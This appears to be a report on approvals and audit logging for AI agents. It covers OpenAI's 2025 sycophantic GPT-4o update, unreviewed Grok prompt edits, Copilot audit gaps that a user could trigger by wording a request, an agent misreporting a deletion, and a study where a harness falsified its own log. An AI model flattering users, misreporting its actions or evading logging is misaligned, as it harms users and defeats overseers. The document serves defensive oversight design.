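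The rule applied to 3,563 of the doses. Nurses fully double-checked 93.5% of these, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In the others, one nurse told the other at least part of what to look for, which is called a *primed* check. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and the checks cost the hospital an estimated A$2.7 million a year.

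Nurses could also ask for a check when the rule didn't require one, and did so for about a quarter of those doses. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they had checked (95% interval 5% to 46%). People may check better when they have a reason to, but nurses chose which doses to have checked, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways.

The Sydney data include too few independent checks to show whether independent checking works. Researchers tested this in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, published in March 2026. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the planted errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%.

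If two nurses each missed 33.7% of errors independently, together they would miss about 11%. The pairs missed 22.3%, which is what the two-reviewer formula gives if they share about half their misses. Nurses making less effort in pairs could produce the same figure, and there was some evidence of this. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. A second check brought no significant benefit for these nurses, but pairs of experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors, compared with 63.2% for experienced nurses alone.

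Other research is similarly mixed:

- Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality, and found insufficient evidence that double-checks reduce errors.
- An older comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.
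- In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had the chance to catch 29 errors at the double-check and caught none. In 14 cases they actually discussed the wrong step without noticing the mistake.
- One evaluation followed 4,417 children over 40 months after the removal of mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines and found no increase in errors or deaths (Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*).
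- Systematic cross-checks between emergency doctors significantly reduced adverse events in a randomised trial of 1,680 patients, as Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, report. Most of the reduction was in near misses.

The design of the check seems to matter a lot. In one simulation listed by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, second nurses using an ordinary checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors. When the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, they caught 80%. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes wards where nurses did primed checks to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures. The researchers called the process "performative at best".

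Software approvers could easily do the same. A reviewer who reads only the requester's summary and clicks "Approve" is doing a primed check.

### External approval of software changes

Many companies send software changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers or specialists outside the team that made the change. DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, has studied this practice by surveying people who work in software. It measures how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team releases changes, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail.

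According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the best-known result on external approval comes from survey data for 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed external approval did worse on the three measures of speed, but had about the same share of failed changes as other teams. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that formal external review is associated with fewer failed changes. DORA suggests that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches, and says its data support this.

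*Accelerate*, the 2018 book that presented the earlier result, concluded that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. That is too strong for a survey correlation. Suppose 15% of changes fail at companies without an approval board, and 20% would fail at a bank without one because its changes are riskier. If a board cuts the bank's rate to 15%, a survey will find no link between boards and failures, even though the board prevents a quarter of the bank's failures. The measure also counts a brief fault and a ruined database as one failed change each, and the figures depend on what respondents remember and choose to report.

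The UK's financial regulator studied about a million changes and found that boards approved more than 90% of major ones, and that some firms rejected none in 2019 (High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023)). As with approval requests for agents, a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Teams may withdraw bad proposals or never submit them. But a board that hasn't refused anything in a year should be able to name changes it improved or delayed.

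DORA recommends that a colleague review code when a developer submits it, combined with automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A colleague knows more about the change than a distant board, but is also more likely to share the developer's assumptions. Automated tests partly make up for this because they don't rely on anyone's memory or attention, although a test the developer wrote can contain the developer's mistake. In June 2026 DORA's guidance still rested on the 2019 report, so it is weak evidence about teams whose agents now write much of the code.

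### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed several checks.

Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the experts' impressions alone, and it released the update.

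The checks were less independent than they looked. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI's trials with users also count those ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery is likely to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the positive result was weak evidence that the training hadn't gone wrong. The experts were judging the model differently, so their doubts were more informative than one would expect from their number.

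By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes to its release process:

- It would formally treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of impressions and when user trials look good.
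- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI didn't specify who can block a launch or how serious a doubt must be to block one. The right threshold depends on how often testers have similar doubts about harmless updates, and OpenAI hasn't published that rate. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, blocking every one they doubt would delay too many releases. If they rarely feel uneasy, ignoring their doubts was a worse mistake than it seemed at the time.

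### Unreviewed changes to Grok's instructions

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, people could avoid the review altogether. The company's chatbot, Grok, receives a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, along with each user's message. A short edit to this prompt can change the answers everyone gets.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to the prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had done this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the line after users, who could read the prompt, pointed it out.

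At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder (2025). xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025)). It reversed the change and promised extra checks on employees' ability to edit the prompt. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so the public could comment on every change, according to the statement quoted by VentureBeat.

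More reviewers would not have prevented either incident, because in both cases nobody submitted the change for review. Instead, the software that loads the prompt should refuse any version without a recorded approval from someone other than its author. Publishing the prompt also helps, but only after the change has reached users.

A sign-off also can't protect users from a change the company itself wants. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions to make it assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users accused the chatbot of shifting to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

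### Designing the sign-off

An approver needs to know enough about the work to recognise a bad request. The organisation should name suitable people in advance and let the software choose among them. Suppose any one of five people can give the second approval, and the requester may ask each in turn until somebody agrees. If each person independently misses 10% of harmful requests, 41% of harmful requests will get a second approval. A refusal should therefore bind the other four unless the requester changes the proposal.

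The approver should be independent of the requester, which rules out anyone who wrote the change or reports to its author. When an agent writes the change, the developer who gave it the task also counts as an author. Each approver should work from the original evidence and record a decision before seeing the other's. Two recorded approvals don't prove that the approvers worked independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports the same problem in hospitals, where a documented double-check isn't necessarily an independent one.

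The organisation can use planted test requests to measure how independent two approvers are. Suppose they separately judge the same 50 harmful requests and each misses five. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of requests missed by both would be about 0.5. Three shared misses would suggest that the approvers tend to miss the same kinds of request, and that the organisation should replace one of them with someone from a different background.

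Approvers should write down the reasons for their decision, including what they checked and what they couldn't. An approver who hasn't done the work can easily write "looks good" but will find it hard to write "I restored the backup on a test machine and it worked." A manager who overrules an objection should also record why.

Authority to refuse a release means little if the approver must first prove that something is wrong. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and OpenAI's testers couldn't measure what felt wrong. A sensible rule would let an approver with a specific doubt delay a release for a fixed period, say two days, while somebody designs a test for that doubt. The approver's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the release date.

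Each request also needs a deadline, so that people don't bypass the process because it is slow. If two approvers each answer in time on 90% of requests, and their delays are independent, about 19% of requests will miss the deadline. Giving each approver an equally reliable deputy reduces this to about 2%.

If an approver doesn't answer, the request should go to a named deputy, and if the deputy doesn't answer either, it should expire without approval. Treating silence as consent would let a harmful change through whenever the approvers are busy or asleep, and the May change to Grok was made in the middle of the night. The exception is an action that makes things safer, such as restoring the previous version of a model, which the organisation can approve in advance so the person on duty doesn't have to wait for two signatures while the harm continues.

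## Recording every action in the audit log

A recorded approval is evidence that someone agreed to an action. An investigator needs the audit log to find out whether the action then happened and what else the agent did. Whoever builds the log has to decide what investigators will need to learn from it, choose fields that capture that information, make each service record the actions it performs, and test whether any events are missing. The test is easy to neglect because the log looks the same whether an entry is missing or the action never happened.

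### Questions and fields

Suppose a production database disappears overnight. Investigators will probably ask most of these questions:

| Question | Field needed |
|---|---|
| What happened, to what, and when? | Action, resource and time |
| Did the request succeed? | Result, including refusals and errors |
| Did a person or an agent send it? | Identity of the sender, and whether it is an agent |
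| Who gave the agent the task? | Identity of the person |
| What else did the agent do during the task? | Session ID |
| Which credential did it use? | ID of the token, but not the token itself |
| Why did the system allow it? | ID of the approval, or version of the rule |

Refusals are worth recording because a series of them may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way around its limits.

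Engineers can check the list by asking whether its fields would have explained a past incident. At PocketOS, for example, a credential field would have linked the deletion to the token Crane created for managing web domains.

Even the time field needs a definition. Microsoft says the date field in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, holds the time when the software generated the log entry. If entries can lag behind actions, investigators need both the time of the action and the time of the entry to put events in the right order.

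Copilot Studio's audit entries also leave out the text of conversations and give only an ID for finding it elsewhere. This lets a company show the entries to people who aren't allowed to read the conversations. However, if an administrator sets the retention period for the text to zero days, the ID can't be used to find it.

### Separating the agent from the person

An entry with a single identity field is ambiguous when an agent acts for someone. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes four fields that help to resolve this for GitHub's own coding agent:

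| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `action` | What the agent did | `pull_request.create` (it proposed a code change) |
| `actor_is_agent` | Whether an agent performed the action | `true` |
| `agent_session_id` | The session that produced the event | A unique string |
| `user` | The person who initiated the event | `octocat` |

An investigator can tell from this example that an agent proposed the change and that octocat had started the agent. Searching for the session ID brings up the session's other events. An analyst who looked only at the `user` field would wrongly conclude that octocat had proposed the change personally.

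These fields work only if the agent has its own identity, because GitHub presumably can't recognise an agent that uses its developer's token. If agents pass work to one another, each entry should also include the ID of the session that started the current one. Otherwise an investigator may find the last agent in the chain but not the person who began it.

GitHub is also testing a feature that sends companies a copy of each request to Copilot and each response. If the text exceeds the size limit, GitHub cuts it and sets the `truncated` field to true. Other logs should also mark shortened entries, so that readers know text is missing and can allow for it.

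### Recording at the service that performs the action

An agent's transcript, the record its own software keeps of a session, is weaker evidence than a log entry made by the storage service, database or mail server that carried out the request.

The agent may describe its actions wrongly, for example by reporting that it "removed temporary files" when its command deleted invoices. Even an accurate transcript may contain only one line for a script that made 200 changes. Someone who steals the agent's token can use it without producing any transcript. In the Drift thefts, the attacker sent requests straight to Salesforce with Drift's tokens, so Salesforce could record them but the chat agent couldn't. An agent may also be able to edit its own transcript, but it normally can't edit a log on another company's servers.

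The service that performs an action receives the actual request, even if a script generated it, and regardless of who sent it. But the service has no record of why the agent sent the request, or of work that stays on the developer's machine. GitHub's audit log, for example, covers agent activity on GitHub's website but not the prompts that users send to Copilot locally. Some companies fill this gap by making Copilot's command-line version send events to their own logging service.

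It is best to keep both the transcripts and the database log, and to join them by session ID. If the database logged a deletion that appears in no transcript, a script or someone using stolen credentials may have made the request. If a transcript contains a deletion that the database never logged, the request may have failed, or the log may be incomplete.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, can find and summarise files that a company stores in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. Microsoft says Copilot's audit records are supposed to include references to the files it accessed. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised files without recording that it had accessed them. He found that a user could cause this deliberately, for any file, by wording the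 request in a certain way. He reported the problem to Microsoft the same day and later described it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

The fault let people with legitimate access to a file read it without leaving evidence, which could help an employee collecting documents before joining a competitor. It didn't give anyone access to forbidden files, because Copilot can only use what the signed-in user is allowed to open. Korman found the fault by accident while trying to produce log entries to test a Pistachio product, so he concluded that ordinary users could also trigger it by chance.

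When Copilot reads a file for someone, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of SharePoint's usual file-access event. Korman thinks this is correct, since the user never opened the file directly. But this approach made the log depend on Copilot's software to name the file. If SharePoint had also logged the access, labelled with both Copilot and the user, the log would still have distinguished Copilot's reads from the user's own, and investigators would have had a second source.

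Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft told Korman in August that it would release the full fix on the 17th. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test soon afterwards in which the audit record included details of the files. This is good evidence that the fix works for the reported problem, though one test can't cover every way of asking for a summary.

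The fault was at least a year old. Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether to tell customers. Korman expected Microsoft to issue a CVE, a public identification number for a security flaw. Microsoft first replied that it issues CVEs only when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that this wasn't its published policy. Microsoft then said the flaw didn't qualify because the company had rated it "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the problem, and he published his account a few days later.

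Microsoft was right that customers had nothing to install, but a fault in a log also affects conclusions that people have already drawn from it. Even after Copilot was updated, a company that had cleared an employee because the log showed no access to a file would want to reconsider, and a hospital might have to tell a regulator that its access records were incomplete. Korman therefore has the better argument about notifying customers, whether or not the flaw deserved a CVE.

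### Administrative changes missing from Copilot Studio's log

A log should also cover changes to the agents themselves. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog noticed that Copilot Studio didn't record some administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. They created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours for late entries, and compared the log with the list. As Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports, four actions had left no entry:

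- changing how the agent checks users' identities
- changing the settings of App Insights, a separate service that can record the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of it.

Together, these gaps could have hidden a data theft. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, switched off the recording of conversations, published the changes and then questioned the agent anonymously. The main audit log wouldn't have recorded the conversation either, because it covers only conversations with logged-in users. Datadog doesn't report that anyone did this.

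Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed the repair. In November, Datadog found the first two actions on the list missing from the log again. By January, the log recorded one of them some of the time. Microsoft said on 2 March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. When Datadog published its report eight days later, it still found the logging of both actions unreliable.

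Another user's test in February may explain part of this. The forum post *Copilot Studio Auditing* (sachinajjaplar, 2026) reports that changing an agent's authentication settings produced a log entry with the label for a new icon. A security team with an alert for authentication changes would have received no warning. The only reply recommended performing each administrative action and writing down the event name that appears, which is sensible advice for any supplier's log.

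In late October 2025, Microsoft also began logging administrators' actions on agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, such as deploying or updating one, according to its *MC1169075* (2025). But Copilot Studio's logging still has gaps by design. According to Microsoft's documentation, it excludes some channels, which the page doesn't name, and records users' events only if they have a Microsoft 365 licence.

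### Microsoft's lost security logs

A service can also generate every entry correctly but lose some on the way to storage. Late on 2 September 2024, Microsoft began losing some of the security logs it keeps for its cloud customers in this way. It had released a fix for a fault in its log collection service, and the fix triggered a bug in a program that uploads the logs, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*.

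The bug caused a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other and none can continue. The program kept collecting entries and storing them on its own machine but couldn't upload them. When that storage filled up, new entries overwrote the oldest ones, as CISO2CISO explains. A check that the program was running and collecting data would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September. Two weeks later its engineers began periodically restarting the affected programs or servers, which helped only partly. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than two weeks of data was partially lost, while ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Customer Security Logs Misplaced Due to Vulnerability* reports that the disruption lasted until early October. The affected services included Entra, which handles logins, and Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks.

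Microsoft ended the fault by reversing the change to its service, and said it had told all affected customers. It could not recover some of the data. Microsoft said no security breach had caused the failure, but customers who were attacked during those weeks may have lost evidence of the attacks.

### Four tests for completeness

In both Copilot cases, people outside Microsoft found the gaps by performing actions and then checking whether the log had recorded them. Organisations can automate this check and combine it with three other tests.

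**Sequence numbers.** The service numbers its entries as it creates them. If the receiver gets entries 4101, 4102 and 4105, it can detect that two are missing. Each server needs its own series, and the receiver must be able to distinguish a restarted counter from a lost entry. This check could detect a failure like Microsoft's in 2024. It can't detect an action for which the service never created an entry, because that leaves no gap in the numbers.

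A script can generate **regular test events** by performing a harmless action every few minutes, such as reading a test file, and checking that a correct entry arrives in time. It should check every field, since the fault in Copilot left out the file and sachinajjaplar's entry had the wrong label. A script that only reads files won't detect unrecorded deletions.

**Alerts on silence.** The receiver raises an alarm when a service sends nothing for longer than usual. If events arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of an empty period of t hours is:

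e^(−λt).

An agent that averages ten logged actions an hour will log nothing in only about one hour in 22,000, so an hour of silence justifies an alarm. An agent that averages two actions a day will log nothing on about 14% of days, and an alarm on each of those days would soon annoy everyone. Regular test events solve this by giving a quiet service something to record. For agents that work only in office hours, the threshold has to change at night.

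Comparing the log with an independent count from another system can reveal missing entries. If a storage provider bills for 10,000 requests and the log contains 9,940, then 60 are missing. This works only if both systems count the same thing, and they don't always. In Copilot Studio, for example, one action can produce several entries. Equal totals can also mislead, because 60 duplicates would hide 60 missing entries. Matching the ID of each request avoids this problem.

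The tests detect different faults:

| Fault | Sequence numbers | Test events | Alert on silence | Independent count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some entries disappear on the way to storage | Yes | Only if a test entry is among them | Usually not | Yes |
| A service stops sending entries | Only once it resumes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One kind of action never produces an entry | No | Yes, if the script performs it | Usually not | Yes, if another system counts it |
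| Entries lack a field or have the wrong label | No | Yes, if the script checks for it | No | Usually not |

These tests are of little use if nobody responds to the results. The organisation also has to decide in advance whether agents may keep working while the log is broken.

### How many actions to trace

Auditors can periodically estimate how much the log is missing by taking a random sample of actions known to have happened and looking for each one in the log. The sample has to come from a separate source, such as the database's own transaction records, because a sample drawn from the log can't include actions that were never logged.

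If a share p of events is missing, the chance that a sample of n actions includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of actions are missing from the log and an auditor traces 300 actions chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing action is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If 0.1% are missing, the auditor needs to trace about 3,000 actions for the same chance.

| Share of events missing | Actions traced | Chance of finding a gap |
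|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

If the auditor finds all n sampled actions in the log, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of all actions are missing. With a sample of 300, up to about 1% could still be missing, which would be 10,000 events in a log that should contain a million.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find gaps in the logging of rare events. Suppose an organisation's agents perform 100,000 actions a month, and ten of these are changes to authentication settings, none of which reach the log. The log is missing 0.01% of actions, so a random sample of 300 actions has about a 3% chance of including a missing one, even though those ten may be more important than all the others.

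The auditor should therefore test each dangerous kind of action separately, as Datadog did. If the service never records an action, one attempt will reveal the problem. If an intermittent fault causes the service to miss the action half the time, one attempt has a 50% chance of exposing the fault, and five attempts have about a 97% chance. The auditor should repeat these tests after the supplier changes the service, because two of Copilot Studio's repaired events stopped working again within weeks.

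### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
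- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

The article leaves the exact fields open for most systems but is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

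Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*). Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission's *Article 26*). Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

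None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them along with the rules on human oversight. The amendment left the wording of all three articles unchanged. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, the same dates as for human oversight. Systems already on the market are exempt on the same terms, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

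Two technical standards will help providers interpret Article 12. Neither was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The draft European standard, EN 18229-1, includes requirements for using risk management to choose which events to log, according to VDE, a German engineering association.

A company could meet all three articles and still have an incomplete log. Article 12 covers what a system is able to record, which doesn't guarantee that every entry is created and reaches the log. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs the system has generated, so they don't help when an entry was never created. For example, a company could have kept every Copilot record for six months and still been unable to find the missing file names. None of the three articles specifically requires a test for missing events.

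Even compliance with the retention duty needs checking. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. GitHub keeps its audit log for 180 days, one to four days short of the six-month legal minimum, depending on the time of year. A company relying on that log to meet the minimum would need to copy it elsewhere, which GitHub recommends anyway for long-term history.

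Six months may also be too short for an investigation. A company that learned of the Copilot fault in August 2025 would have needed a year of logs to check for suspicious summaries dating back to Bargury's talk.

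## Protecting the log and the data in it

A company that keeps its logs for a year instead of six months can investigate older incidents, but it also gives people more time to alter the logs or steal data from them. Anyone who can get text into a log may also be able to attack the software that reads it. Defences against these dangers can conflict. For example, deleting someone's personal data from a log can look like tampering.

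### A hash chain with three entries

Someone who has deleted the wrong folder may want to change the log entry afterwards. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It uses hashes, which are fingerprints of text like the commit hashes that identify versions of code. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the hash of entry i is:

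h(i) = H(h(i − 1) ‖ i ‖ content of entry i).

Here is a chain with three entries and made-up, shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened the invoices folder | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Agent deleted the invoices folder | 7a1c | e94b |
| 3 | Agent emailed a report | e94b | 30d8 |

Suppose someone changes "deleted" to "copied" in entry 2.

1. Anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 now gets 5f02 instead of e94b, which reveals the edit.
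2. To hide this, the editor replaces e94b with 5f02 as the entry's own hash. But entry 3 still gives e94b as the previous hash.
3. The editor corrects entry 3 as well, which changes its own hash from 30d8 to c61a.

The chain is consistent again, so a checker who has only the log will find nothing wrong. A checker who noted down 30d8 before the edit will see that the latest hash has changed. That one hash protects all three entries because it depends on all of them. The checker can also use it to detect the removal of the last entry, which the log alone would not show because no later hash depends on that entry.

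Somebody has to keep the latest hash where the log's owner can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system that runs on a separate machine from the agent and supplies the latest hash on request, so that operators can copy it to storage that blocks deletion. If the owner might tamper with the log, another organisation should hold the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator also runs the append-only store. A digital signature doesn't solve this either, because an owner who holds the signing key can sign an altered log.

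Entries written since the last outside copy have no protection. If a company sends the latest hash to its auditor every hour, someone can rewrite up to an hour of entries without being caught.

### Merkle trees

The owner of a hash-chained log can prove that an old entry is in it only by supplying everything between that entry and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that this might take 800 MB for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their own method, based on a Merkle tree, took 3 KB.

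A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, and finally a single top hash. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the owner supplies the entry and three hashes:

| Step | The owner supplies | The checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of entry 4 | Hash covering entries 3–4 |
| 2 | Hash covering entries 1–2 | Hash covering entries 1–4 |
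| 3 | Hash covering entries 5–8 | Top hash |

If the result matches a top hash that the checker already trusts, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it. A proof for N entries needs about log₂ N hashes, so doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A log of 16 entries needs 4 hashes, and a log of a million needs about 20, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The checker doesn't need to read the other entries, so a company can prove to a customer that an entry is in the log without showing them anyone else's data.

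The owner can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, in the same order. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), this takes at most about three times as many hashes. A dishonest owner could still show different versions of the log to different readers. But if readers check each new version against the last one they saw, the owner has to maintain the different versions forever, and two readers who were shown different versions can expose the deception by comparing top hashes. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to perform these checks, because tampering otherwise goes undetected.

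Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods in a log for AI agents. They tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two entries:

| Tampering | Chain alone | With Merkle trees | With hashes published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
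| Reorder entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Create a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, as in the three-entry example. The full system added about 48 microseconds per entry, which is negligible compared with the time most agent actions take.

The researchers published their hashes on a public blockchain. They estimated that protecting 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Most companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend it mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. For internal audits, they consider it enough to keep a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite.

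### What a valid chain does not prove

A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. It can't show that the entry was true, or that the software recorded every event. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with an agent's *harness*, the program that calls tools for the model and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made the harness falsify its log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

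Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with the software. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, an unmodified harness called SWE-agent saved logs that lacked some of the model's tool calls. One cause was that it accepted only one call at a time. If the model sent several, the harness rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log looked complete.

Comparing a log with a separate record detects tampering more reliably than reading the log carefully. When the researchers altered logs in one place, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing each log with a record of the messages between harness and model, made outside the harness, exposed 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though with so few logs the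 true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%.

Better cryptography can't close this gap, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. In one case, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so nobody can confirm the claim from the log alone, however many signatures it has.

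Every outgoing email passes through the firm's mail gateway, so the gateway would have a record of the third email. If the approval records are complete and contain no approval for it, that one email is enough to disprove the claim. Proving the claim is harder because it requires an independent record of every email. Zhao therefore advises customers whose supplier advertises "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent doesn't write.

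### How a log becomes a leak

An agent's log can contain anything the agent has read or written. A user may paste in a patient's letter, or the agent may open a configuration file that contains a token, as happened at PocketOS. The harness may then copy the whole file into the log as a tool result.

In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz took only minutes to find a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, which included users' chats, access keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. Visitors also had full control of the database, so they could presumably have altered or deleted the log. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported it.

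Four measures could limit such a leak:

| Measure | Likely effect at DeepSeek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: remove secrets before storing the text | Fewer keys and names exposed | Misses some secrets and may remove evidence |
| Separate storage for content | Times and actions exposed, but not chats | Fails if the same mistake exposes both stores |
| Restricted reading | Strangers kept out | One stolen account may be enough to get in |
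| Short retention | Little, because the log was new | Destroys evidence |

The exposed entries went back only about three weeks, to 6 January, so a 30-day retention limit would not have removed any of them. Short retention helps most with logs that have built up over years.

Redaction software can recognise access keys that have a fixed format, but it will probably miss a sentence such as "the password is my dog's name". If it catches 99% of 10,000 secrets, 100 remain in the log, so a redacted log still needs protection. Redaction should also leave investigators some way to connect entries. For example, the software can replace a token with a code computed from the token and a secret key, so investigators can see that two entries used the same token. An ordinary hash, which has no secret key, isn't safe for data like phone numbers, because a thief can hash every possible number and look for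 a match.

The log can keep the time, the action and a hash of the content, with the content itself stored elsewhere. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement because logging full content becomes expensive on long runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the other 997. But a court or a thief with the master key for the batch can read every entry in it.

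Storing conversations separately from times and actions, and restricting who can read them, seems the best default for most organisations. Security staff can then search the times and actions every day, and open a conversation only when they have a reason. The content store should log each time someone opens a conversation, since the people allowed to read it can also misuse it.

### Deleting data without breaking the chain

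Separate storage also allows different retention periods. An organisation might keep content for 30 days and the rest of the log for two years. If investigators discover a fault after a year, as with Copilot's missing file names, they can still see who did what but can no longer read the conversations.

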